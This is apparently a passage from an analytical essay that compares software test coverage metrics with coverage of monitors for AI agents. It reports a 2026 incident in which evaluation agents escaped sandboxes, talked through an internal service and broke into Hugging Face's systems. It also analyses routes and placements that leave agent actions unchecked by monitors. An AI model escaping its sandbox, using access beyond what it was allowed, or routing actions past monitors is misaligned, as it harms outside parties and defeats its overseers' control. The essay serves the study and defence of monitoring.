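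The kind of fault also affects how often it infects the state. Mutants that shift a boundary, like the fault in line 6, did so in only 29% of runs, compared with 80% for mutants that reverse a condition. On average, 41% of the mutants that survived had left an error where the test code could have checked it, so developers needed better checks rather than new inputs to catch them.

### Checked coverage

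*Checked coverage* (Schuler and Zeller, 2013) proposes a measure that would have exposed the gap in the membership test. Checked coverage is the share of a program's statements that contribute to a result that some test checks. A tool records a test run and works backwards from each check. It marks the statements that computed the checked value, those that supplied their inputs, and the conditions that determined whether they ran. Statements that ran without influencing any check don't count.

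In the membership function, the return value and the wallet, which the test checks, depend on lines 2, 3, 4 and 8. Lines 5, 6 and 7 affect only the membership status, which the test doesn't check. Checked coverage is therefore four of seven lines, or 57%, and the faulty line is one of the three not included.

Schuler and Zeller found a more extreme case in Jaxen, a library for searching XML documents. One of its parsers had 83% statement coverage and 0% checked coverage. The only test that used the parser checked that a list of inputs caused no errors. It didn't check what the parser returned, so it would have passed even if the output was wrong.

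All seven projects in the study had lower checked coverage than statement coverage. Commons-Lang, a collection of Java utilities, had 73% checked coverage and 99% statement coverage, and Joda-Time had 50% and 81%. The largest gap, 28% against 94% in XStream, is partly an artefact, because a central part of that program manipulates memory in a way the tool couldn't trace.

They also deleted checks at random to see which measures would drop. With three quarters of the checks gone, checked coverage fell by 36% on average and the mutation score by 29%, while statement coverage fell least in every project. Even with all the checks gone, the test suites still killed 54% of the mutants they had killed before, mostly because those mutants crashed the program. A test suite can therefore have a respectable mutation score even if its checks are very poor.

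Checked coverage is also limited, because it measures whether a check exists but not whether the check is any good. In the Jaxen parser, checking only that the result isn't null raises checked coverage from 0% to 65%, although almost any wrong answer would pass. A developer could also raise it by checking that an object equals itself. Schuler and Zeller therefore advise managers not to use it to evaluate developers.

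It is also slow to compute. It took about 82 minutes for one module of AspectJ, an extension of Java, though mutation testing took about 20 hours. *State Field Coverage* (2025) lists heavy computation among the limitations of most existing ways to assess oracles.

### Triggering a fault and detecting it

Language models now write both code and tests, and their tests can be much better at triggering a fault than at detecting it. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had five models write 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks. They found 73,785 faulty programs by comparing the programs' behaviour with that of correct reference solutions. They kept only the hardest fault for each model and task, which left 6,066.

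In their terms, a test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from the correct one. The test detects the fault if its own oracle also rejects the faulty result. Triggering therefore requires reaching, infecting and propagating, and detection also requires revealing.

A language model wrote a pool of tests for the faulty programs. For each fault, the researchers drew tests from the pool at random and kept a test only if it raised coverage, until the selection had the same coverage as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for each criterion. Averaged over the twenty combinations of model and benchmark, the results were as follows:

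| Criterion used to select tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

Test suites that triggered a fault detected it only about one time in twenty. More coverage of the same kind would hardly help, because most of the detection failures occur after the tests have triggered the wrong behaviour. Hamidi and colleagues say much of this happens because a model given faulty code tends to record the code's wrong output as the expected result. The same problem probably affected Tambon and colleagues' tests.

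The researchers then hid the code from the model and had it write new checks from the task description alone. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average for suites selected by mutation score, and from 1% to 28.6% in the best case. It didn't change at all for suites selected by statement or branch coverage. The researchers say they expected this because the new checks leave the test inputs unchanged. But better checks should improve detection however the inputs were chosen, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

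The low percentages describe deliberately hard faults. About a third of the tests triggered a typical fault among the original 73,785, so the low percentages don't mean that such tests miss 98% of all mistakes in AI-written code.

### The aviation rule

Aviation provides the best case for making coverage compulsory. Under the certification standard DO-178B, since replaced by DO-178C, tests must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical aircraft software, whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing.

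*An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) defines a condition as a basic true-or-false expression and a decision as the whole expression that controls what the program does next. MC/DC requires the tests to use every point of entry and exit and to make every condition and every decision come out both true and false. The tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay fixed.

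Suppose that a program applies the brakes if `on_ground and (braking or override)`. Four tests are enough:

| Test | `on_ground` | `braking` | `override` | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | true | false | true |
| B | false | true | false | false |
| C | true | false | false | false |
| D | true | false | true | true |

Tests A and B differ only in `on_ground`, A and C only in `braking`, and C and D only in `override`. The decision changes within each pair, so the tests show that each condition can affect it independently. Tests A and B alone would satisfy decision coverage but would miss a broken `override`. Testing every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 for a decision with ten conditions, whereas the number of tests needed for MC/DC grows only linearly with the number of conditions.

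Under the standard, testers derive tests from the software's requirements rather than from its code, then measure coverage to find what those tests missed. Unexecuted code may mean that the testers forgot a case, that the requirements omit something the program does, or that the code serves no purpose.

Dupuy and Leveson followed this procedure on the program of about 6,000 lines that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a science satellite built for NASA. Tests based on the specification found several errors. Coverage tools then showed that these tests had not run some of the code, mainly routines for handling problems such as a failed sensor. Most of the tests added to cover this code confirmed that it was correct, but some exposed new errors. In one, the program crashed after selecting an incorrect magnetometer value.

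Another error had already affected the program's behaviour unnoticed. The software originally recorded the satellite's solar paddles as stowed (0) or deployed (1). The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all deployed" became 15, but parts of the code still compared the value with 1. With the paddles out, the program calculated as if they were stowed. The simulations were a weak oracle for this error because the difference was too small for the testers to see. They found it only because the coverage analysis showed code that never ran.

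The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, because only 11% of the program's decisions contained more than one condition, and it exposed a problem that tests for decision coverage could have missed. But Dupuy and Leveson studied only one program, and they didn't compare the result with what the testers would have found by spending the same time on more tests based on the specification. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report an industry survey in which many developers called the cost of MC/DC exorbitant.

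### When coverage becomes the goal

A developer can also satisfy the rule by having a tool generate tests from the code until coverage is complete. *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, by Gay, Staats and colleagues, examined how this affects fault detection in four avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients.

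The researchers planted 250 mutants in each system and used a model checker to search for inputs that would satisfy each requirement of the criterion. They then removed redundant tests and compared the resulting suites with random suites of the same size. The table gives the median share of mutants that each kind of suite found when the oracle checked only the system's outputs, as is usual in practice. The last two columns are for observable MC/DC, a stricter criterion that also requires the effect of each condition to reach an output.

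| System | MC/DC suites | Random, same size | Observable MC/DC suites | Random, same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 90.1% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% | 97.5% | 77.4% |
| Cockpit display, first part | 18.6% | 36.0% | 90.5% | 83.5% |
| Cockpit display, second part | 79.8% | 86.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
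| Infusion pump, dosing | 31.6% | 11.3% | 43.3% | 12.1% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% | 58.3% | 15.4% |

In all four avionics systems, the suites generated for MC/DC found fewer mutants than random suites did, even though they achieved at least 95% MC/DC. In the first part of the cockpit display, the same suites found 18.6% of the mutants when the oracle checked only the outputs, and 88.6% when it could inspect every internal variable. The tests reached the faults and corrupted the program's internal state, but most of the errors never propagated to an output, so checking only the outputs missed them.

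The tool was not required to generate tests that made errors propagate to an output. Its tests were usually one or two steps long, set only the inputs needed to satisfy the criterion, and left the others at their default values. Random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied every input, so an error had more chances to spread. When the criterion was changed to require an effect on an output, the generated suites did better than random ones in every system.

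Random testing did badly on the other three systems because much of their behaviour occurs only under very specific conditions. On the docking system, it satisfied fewer than half of the MC/DC requirements.

The infusion pump also came with real faults, seven of them in the dosing software. On these the MC/DC result reversed, and only 1.8% of the generated tests failed, compared with 27.3% of the random ones. Gay and colleagues suggest that the generated tests were too short for the errors to reach an output. They add that many of the real faults were forgotten features or ambiguities in the specification, which code coverage can't reveal. The share of failing tests is a rough measure, however, because one easy-to-detect fault can make many tests fail.

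Coverage worked better for choosing among existing tests. For the vertical flight guidance system, random tests selected for observable MC/DC found 90.7% of the mutants, compared with 80.2% for an equal amount of unselected random testing. Chen and colleagues got a similar result using coverage to select from developers' own tests. In both cases, the tests had been created for reasons other than raising coverage. Gay and colleagues therefore recommend applying coverage afterwards, to find areas that the tests missed.

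### Neuron coverage

Researchers who test neural networks have had a similar dispute about coverage. Statement coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because a few inputs can execute all of its code while exercising little of what it has learned. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana, 2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The paper's tool searched for inputs that raised neuron coverage and made several networks trained for the same task disagree, using the disagreement as the test oracle.

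Li, Ma, Xu and Cao (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that coverage-based testing tools find errors mainly because they search for inputs altered to fool the network, rather than because of coverage. With natural inputs, they found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of errors. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) used neuron coverage as a target and found that raising it led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and more skewed predictions.

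In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023), Yuan, Pang and Wang defended the general idea of neuron coverage with a different measure of how the outputs of a whole layer of neurons are distributed. They reported that it reflects the diversity of the test inputs and guides the search for errors better than earlier criteria. The measure still can't determine whether the network's answers are correct, so the tester also needs an oracle, which is a separate way to check them.

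### From tests to monitors

To catch a harmful action, a monitor must first examine it, just as a test must run the faulty code. Evidence of the harm must then appear in what the monitor reads, as an error must propagate to where a test can check it. Finally, the monitor must judge the action correctly, as the test oracle must detect the error. In the formula for residual risk, c covers the first step and d covers everything after it, up to the flag. A monitor can therefore examine every action and still miss every harmful one, just as tests can run all the code without checking any results.

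The comparison also helps show where detection fails. A monitor that reads a log of database calls without the queries is like the membership test that did not check the membership status. A monitor that relies on an agent's explanation of its own actions is like a language model that derives the expected results from faulty code.

The analogy with software testing does not hold for inputs, because testers choose theirs while a monitor receives whatever the agent does. When the HETE-2 team saw that no test had exercised the code for a failed sensor, they could simulate the failure. A monitor's record may contain no example of the most dangerous kind of action, and 100% coverage of that record doesn't show how the monitor would judge one. But the record comes from real use and includes requests that no tester would have thought of.

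Choosing the input also makes it easier to decide whether the output is correct. A tester who starts the account with 10 dollars can work out the correct result in advance, whereas a monitor has to judge actions that nobody foresaw, often when it is unclear exactly what the user wanted.

A monitor may also get only one chance to catch an agent's harmful action, because the action happens once and the damage may be done before anyone looks again. A fault in code stays there until someone removes it, so if one test misses it, other tests may still find it before release.

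## Count-based coverage and the choice of what to count

Count-based coverage gives every unit of activity equal weight. It is the easiest kind of monitor coverage to compute because it needs only two totals, but the result depends on which unit is counted and which systems are included in the denominator. Either choice can change the figure by tens of percentage points.

### Actions, sessions, tokens and traffic

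A company can count individual actions, whole sessions, or tokens. A session runs from a user's request to the end of the agent's work on it, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. "Traffic" usually means the volume of data passing between agents and the models that drive them. It has no standard unit, so two companies reporting traffic may have counted different things.

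Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 sessions in a week. In each of the 900 short sessions, the agent takes 10 actions and writes 500 tokens per action. In each of the 100 long sessions, it takes 400 actions and writes 1,000 tokens per action, because harder work needs more reasoning. The monitor examines every short session and half of the long ones.

| Unit | Examined | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
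| Sessions | 950 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Actions | 29,000 | 49,000 | 59% |
| Tokens written | 24.5 million | 44.5 million | 55% |
| Traffic, as tokens sent to the model | 4 billion | 8 billion | 50% |

The traffic total is so large because a language model keeps no memory between steps. At each step, the software sends it the text of the session so far. The amount sent in a session therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and long sessions account for nearly all of the total.

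All four figures are correct, and no unit always gives the lowest one. If the monitor had instead examined every long session and half of the short ones, coverage would be 55% by session, 91% by action, 95% by token and almost 100% by traffic. Actions are usually the most useful unit, because agents do harm through actions and c in the residual risk formula is a probability per action. A session count also needs a rule for sessions the monitor read only partly.

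"Examined" can be as ambiguous as the unit being counted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that begins with activation classifiers, small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They escalate possible problems to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which look at the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, from these detectors to an investigation, followed by a human response. By design, the first layer covers 100% of tokens, and the next covers only the share that the first escalates, which could be well under 1%.

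Either figure works in the formula if the detection rate refers to the same layer. If the detectors escalate 70% of harmful actions and the investigators flag 90% of those, the whole system flags 63% of harmful actions. A company that combined the detectors' 100% coverage with the investigators' 90% detection rate would considerably overstate its performance, even though both numbers are true.

Layers like these are meant to reduce the cost of monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, even though detectors that use little computing power do most of the monitoring.

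### Leaving out a system

Which systems are counted can matter more than which unit is counted. Suppose a company's main agent platform handles 900,000 actions a month, and its monitor examines 99.9% of them, or 899,100. A research system that isn't connected to the monitor handles another 300,000. Coverage of all the company's agent actions is then 899,100 out of 1,200,000, or 74.9%.

Perfecting the monitor on the main platform would add 900 examined actions. Connecting the research system would add 150,000, even if the monitor examined half of its actions. A company that looks only at the 99.9% could easily work on improving the main platform's monitor instead of connecting the research system.

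Overall coverage can also fall while coverage rises in every system. Suppose that in the next month coverage reaches 100% on the main platform and rises from zero to 10% on the research system, which grows to 900,000 actions. The monitor now examines 990,000 of 1,800,000 actions, or 55%, down from 74.9%. If the use of agents grows fastest in new systems that aren't yet connected to the monitor, coverage can improve in each system while the unmonitored part of the company expands.

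The overall figure is easy to inflate too. If the company also counts a million harmless file reads, all of which the monitor examines, coverage in the first month rises from 74.9% to 86.3%, even though the monitor examines no more dangerous actions than before.

Two monitors with the same published coverage can differ greatly in how likely they are to miss a harmful project entirely, depending on whether their gaps are scattered or concentrated. For example, two monitors might each cover 75% of actions, and a harmful project might require five actions. If the first monitor misses actions at random, the chance that all five go unexamined is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If the quarter that the second monitor misses is all on one system it isn't connected to, and the project is equally likely to occur anywhere, that chance is 25%.

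### Two figures for OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. This figure covers only its own staff's work with coding agents. OpenAI said the unmonitored traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

A much less favourable estimate appeared in October. According to the Reuters report *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026), METR estimated that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring when the agents ran on models that matched or exceeded GPT-5.5.

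The two figures are compatible. OpenAI's March figure was a share of coding traffic, while METR's was a share of all agent traffic from the stronger models. The estimates were also made months apart, and OpenAI introduced new models and new uses for them in between. Still, a reader who took the 99.9% to describe all of OpenAI's agents would have been badly misled, since METR estimated that between 6% and 25% of the traffic it counted was outside the monitoring system.

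"Eligible" is also weaker than "examined". Traffic is eligible if the monitoring system is supposed to receive it, but the system may be down or may receive an incomplete record. METR's range is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of traffic examined. If OpenAI had examined 99.9% of the eligible traffic, that would have been between 74.9% and 93.9% of the total.

METR had unusually deep access to the company's systems, yet its upper estimate of the unmonitored share is about four times its lower one. Counting everything a company's agents do is apparently hard even from the inside, so coverage figures given to a tenth of a percentage point are probably more precise than their denominators justify.

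### The evaluations outside the count

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows that agents can do a great deal that a coverage figure doesn't count. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. They found ways out, communicated with one another through an internal service they were meant to use only for installing software, and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for answers to their tasks.

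At the time, OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning along with its actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the monitors covered many of the company's largest training runs and "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage", but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

The first of the four premises linking coverage to safety, that the denominator is complete, therefore failed. An evaluation isn't coding traffic, so a figure like the one from March would have excluded the agents' actions during the break-in from both its numerator and its denominator. OpenAI could have monitored 99.9% of coding traffic throughout July without the incident lowering that number.

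The premise that unexamined actions are no more dangerous than the rest failed too. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development* that it had left these evaluations out while it concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest, which were its staff's use of the most capable models and the training of those models. That was a reasonable way to divide limited resources, but OpenAI underestimated how dangerous the evaluations were. They gave agents hacking tasks, removed the classifiers that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work, and allowed far more reasoning than customers can buy. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full capabilities, which ordinary safeguards would have hidden.

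After the incident, the company measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks under different conditions. The rate could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt (the standing instructions) and surrounding software that customers get. The measurements don't compare evaluations with ordinary coding, so they don't give the relative danger of the unmonitored work. They do suggest that an evaluation without the usual safeguards can be far more dangerous per action than everyday use. If so, weighting actions by expected harm would give a very different coverage figure.

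Other monitoring did notice something. OpenAI's ordinary security tools, which watch networks and accounts and don't read the models' reasoning, raised several alerts. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What staff or security tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw internet access that the rules did not allow | The leaders who handled the alert in July did not recognize the significance of the messages between agents |
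| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed known weaknesses and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and connected them to Hugging Face's break-in the next day |

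These alerts bear on the assumption that flags bring a timely response. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a tool examined the activity and flagged it to people who correctly identified its source. Examination and detection had both succeeded for this alert, but the harm still followed because the evaluation continued. The response on 5 July was faster and more thorough, but it addressed the weaknesses in the software more than the agents that had learned to look for them.

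It is not clear from OpenAI's account why the on-call staff let the evaluation run. One plausible reason is that a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so an alert traced to one may seem harmless. If so, knowing the source of the alert reassured the staff when it should have made them more worried.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI has conceded much of this. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the accompanying summary says they "should" have.

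### Whether the current monitors would have caught it

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. The monitors probably would have found something, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A page quoting that reasoning would also have been harder to dismiss than an alert about network activity.

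But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what had happened. For its retrospective reviews, the company improved the monitors' recall (the share of relevant behaviour they find) specifically for the kinds of behaviour in this incident. If the current system benefits from that work, then the July records test it on behaviour it was improved to find. The result shows that the monitors would probably catch a repeat of this incident. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of incident, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

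The estimate also covers only the page to staff, not their response. The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI two weeks, far longer than the day or so that the monitors would have provided, and the agents still reached Hugging Face. So the monitors would have prevented the break-in only if the staff had responded differently this time. OpenAI has changed its procedure to make that more likely. It aims to send a notice within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, anyone who wanted to stop the evaluation in effect had to justify doing so.

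A rule like this is demanding when the number of sessions is very large. Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in a single record is not the same as raising useful alerts across millions of them. For example, if a hypothetical company monitors a million harmless sessions and wrongly sends a serious alert for one in a thousand, its staff receive 1,000 false alerts and, at 30 minutes each, need 500 hours to clear them. Unless the company reduces false alarms or hires more people as it extends coverage, the alerts that matter are likely to get less attention.

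Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, found that AI-written analysis of the incident was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's conclusion that chain-of-thought monitoring may not be a particularly effective defence goes further than this evidence. Reconstructing weeks of activity by many agents is much harder than recognizing that one of them is using stolen credentials, and a monitor can be useful without explaining everything it flags. Greenblatt's finding matters more for the later stages, where automated investigators summarize a case for the people who decide what to do.

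OpenAI also tested auto-review, a feature of its coding product Codex in which a second model checks tool calls before they run, but only those that need elevated permissions. Its coverage of all actions may therefore be low. In preliminary experiments, it would still have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July records that OpenAI tried, because most of those actions were among the calls it checks.

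Later models may also be harder to monitor than those of July. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes. Better base models and some design changes improved models' ability to work without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but they expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The detection rate could then fall even if coverage stayed at 100%.

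### A scope set by model capability

OpenAI responded to the incident by changing the denominator. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which the model uses tools. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, a stronger model, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. For Astra, the requirement extends to every use with tools, including everyday work.

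A rule based on capability applies to a model whatever it is used for. Under the earlier approach, a team could start a new kind of work with a powerful model, and the monitors would not cover it until somebody judged the work risky. The new rule would clearly have covered the July evaluations, because Sol took part in them and the internal research model that caused most of the damage was comparable to Sol in scale.

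The rule still depends on knowing how capable a model is. Companies learn this largely through evaluations, which is where this incident happened. A model still in training can also cross the threshold before anyone has measured it. It would be safer to treat any new model as in scope until tests show that it falls below the threshold, although some of the monitoring would turn out to be unnecessary.

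The rule also leaves a gap between the two tiers. For a model that matches Sol but isn't in Astra's class, it covers training and evaluations but not ordinary use with tools. OpenAI fills part of this gap by monitoring its staff's coding agents, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The rule and the goal both define a denominator for coverage, but they don't measure how much the monitors actually examine.

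Different thresholds make comparisons harder. METR's estimate covers models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's rule begins at GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI reported 99% coverage under its rule, that would not show it had closed the gap METR found, because some of the traffic METR counted may come from models below OpenAI's threshold.

Words such as "all" and "universal" have the same weakness. In a statement about Astra, OpenAI says it has implemented "universal monitoring for risky actions". Such a claim can be true and reassuring, but it depends on how the company decides which actions are risky. If the software misclassifies a dangerous action as routine, that action is left out of the denominator, so the monitoring still counts as universal.

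### What a simple count can find

Count-based coverage is most useful for finding systems that nobody monitors. To find them, a company needs a total that doesn't come from the monitor. The servers that run its models are a good source, since an agent must call a model to take each step, and the servers can record every call and the system that made it. Comparing that record with the list of calls the monitor received gives a coverage figure for each system. In the earlier example, this comparison would show the research system with 300,000 actions and 0% coverage, while a report on the main platform would omit it.

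This comparison takes much less work than measuring a detection rate because nobody has to judge whether any action was harmful. It could have exposed the gap that METR found at Anthropic in March 2026, where the monitoring missed calls by subagents, because the servers would have recorded more calls than the monitor received. It could also have shown that OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations were running without chain-of-thought monitors. Someone would still have had to decide that the missing monitors were a problem, and the company's view of which uses were riskiest might have led them to accept the gap.

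Counts also help engineers notice when a monitor stops working. If coverage is normally 99.9% and drops to 60% one afternoon, something has probably broken, and an engineer can look for the cause before anyone knows whether an agent did harm. Daily or hourly figures are much better for this than yearly ones. A monitor that fails completely for one day in a 30-day month can still have 96.7% coverage for the month. If activity is steady, a monitor can examine nothing for almost nine consecutive hours and still have 99.9% coverage for the year.

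## Path-based coverage of routes and sequences of actions

Path-based coverage starts from the ways an agent could act, so it can expose a gap before any agent has used it, whereas a count includes only actions that have already happened. "Path" here can mean either the route by which an action takes effect or the sequence of actions in a run. In the session with the old branches, the agent could list and then delete them by two routes, shell commands or direct requests to the server, and the sequence would be the same.

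A monitor can have high coverage of routes and low coverage of sequences, or the reverse. If it receives actions from every route but judges each action alone, it never examines a sequence. If it reads whole sessions but receives only the shell commands, the sequences it reads omit any actions taken through other routes.

### Checking every access

The idea that a check should apply to every route is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles for protecting stored information. The course page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* quotes the one they called complete mediation as "Every access to every object must be checked". A system that checks 14 of the 15 routes to a file violates this principle, because the file can still be reached through the unchecked route.

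Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that even systems designed with security as a priority have flaws that make it possible to bypass the intended limits, and that nobody had a complete method for keeping such flaws out of large systems. Fifty years later, this is still a good reason to measure which routes a monitor checks instead of relying on its design documents.

### Fifteen routes and eight placements

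Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) made such a measurement for AI agents in *guardscope*. They began with the harness, the ordinary software around a language model that turns its output into actions. An action may run as a function inside the harness, start a separate program, open a network connection, call a tool on the same computer or another one, go to a second agent, or wait in a scheduler. Toyoda and colleagues divided these possibilities into 15 routes.

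The researchers then described eight placements for a monitor, including no monitor at all. One is a gateway, a checkpoint on the connection between the harness and its tools. Other monitors run inside the harness or in the kernel, the core of the operating system, through which programs open files and connections. For each placement, the researchers worked out which routes pass through the monitor.

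| Placement | Routes checked by design, out of 15 | What the monitor can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | Full text of the tool request |
| The same gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | Full text of the tool request |
| Gateway for remote and local tools, with the same block | 3 | Full text of the tool request |
| The harness's own permission rules | 5 | Tool, arguments and session |
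| Permission rules plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

The table leaves out routes that a placement checks only in some set-ups. It also doesn't count blocking. The second gateway blocks a route that the first leaves open, which may prevent a lot of harm, but the table shows each gateway checking one route of 15.

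A kernel monitor checks the most routes but has the least information about what an action means. In the branch session, a monitor inside the harness could read the deletion command. A kernel monitor would record that a program had started and connected to the server, which also happens when the agent only lists the branches. Kernel records contain no message contents, don't identify the tool or session, and include programs unrelated to the agent.

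Moving a monitor to the kernel may therefore raise c and lower d in the formula for residual risk. Suppose a harness monitor examines half of the harmful actions and flags 80% of those, while a kernel monitor examines 90% and flags 30% of those. The harness monitor flags 40% of all harmful actions, and the kernel monitor flags 27% despite its higher coverage.

Combining placements helps only if they check different routes. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission rules gives more information about the same five routes. Five of the 15 routes go unchecked in any combination without a kernel monitor. A kernel monitor and a harness monitor together would check 14 routes by design, and whether they check the last one depends on the set-up. Toyoda and colleagues recommend this kind of combination, but when they classified existing products, gateways were the largest group and very few products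 worked in the kernel.

The number of routes, 15, is partly a matter of judgement. The researchers built the list by tracing how actions take effect in existing harnesses, and two AI models proposed and criticized candidate lists. Nobody has shown that the list is complete. The number also depends on how finely one divides the routes. Two of them reach a tool on the same computer and differ only in the type of local connection. If the researchers had merged those two, the broadest gateway would check two routes of 14 instead of three of 15, and its coverage would drop from 20% to 14% without any change to the gateway.

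### What the tested monitors checked

A design shows what a monitor could check, so Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions through a working harness to find out what real monitors do check. They used a script instead of a language model so that every run contained the same actions. They started each run only after the monitor had refused one forbidden action, because a monitor that was still starting up would have appeared to miss actions.

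The researchers checked the monitor's records against those of a separate sensor in the kernel. If the sensor recorded an action but the monitor had recorded no decision about it, the action had gone unchecked. If the monitor reported a refusal, they searched the kernel record for traces of the action to make sure it hadn't run. Like Zhao's experiment, this method relies on a second record that the system under test doesn't write.

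ActPlane, the kernel monitor in the test, checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. It missed all seven tool calls because it had no hook for them. A hook is a point in the system where a monitor attaches its own code. ActPlane also missed one network action because of a gap described in its documentation.

The figures 13 of 15 and seven of 15 have different denominators, so the difference between them isn't a drop in coverage. The first counts routes that any monitor in the kernel could check, and the second counts individual actions that one product, ActPlane, did check. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so the results for the other 11 rest on analysis alone. The share of actions checked also depends on the mix in the test set. If the set had included seven more tool calls, ActPlane would have checked seven of 22 actions, or 32%, with no change in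 the monitor itself.

Monitors with the same coverage can miss different actions. Like ActPlane, the harness's permission rules combined with a gateway checked seven of the 15 actions, but these were the seven tool calls, all of which ActPlane missed. Together, the two monitors would have covered 14 of the 15 if both worked as well side by side, but the researchers didn't run that combination.

"Checked" means only that the action passed through a point where the monitor could make a decision about it. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test whether those decisions were right. Coverage can also depend on the system where the monitor is installed. ActPlane failed to load on two of the Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried, so it couldn't check any actions on them.

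### Counting checkpoints and controls

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) measures coverage by stage instead of by route. The seven stages are forming a plan, retrieving information, selecting a tool, filling in the arguments, committing the action, receiving the output and leaving an audit record. Mediation coverage is the share of these stages at which a system can intervene.

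A system that can intervene only when the agent commits an action has a mediation coverage of one in seven, or 14%, but this is the last point at which a monitor can stop an action without undoing anything. Claude Code's auto mode classifier works at this point, and it blocked most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A system that could intervene only at the audit record would also have 14% coverage, although the action would already have happened. Tallam acknowledges that the points differ in cost and defensive value. He considers the planning stage the most powerful because a monitor there can judge all the intended steps together, but current agent software gives monitors the least access to it.

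A third measure is based on the designer's list of controls. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collect categories from security standards, threat classes, component types and common agent designs. Their design coverage score is the share of these items for which at least one control enforces a rule, monitors the behaviour or records it. A threat that the system only logs therefore counts as fully covered.

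Tripathi and colleagues write that "Coverage is not proof of security" and that a documented control can still fail to act during some runs. In their tests, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a policy, so about one in twenty went ahead without intervention. Interventions included refusing and asking a person for approval.

The same product could check five of 15 routes, intervene at one of seven points and score 100% on design coverage. These figures can't be converted into one another, so a claim of "path coverage" means little unless it lists the paths it covers and those it was measured against.

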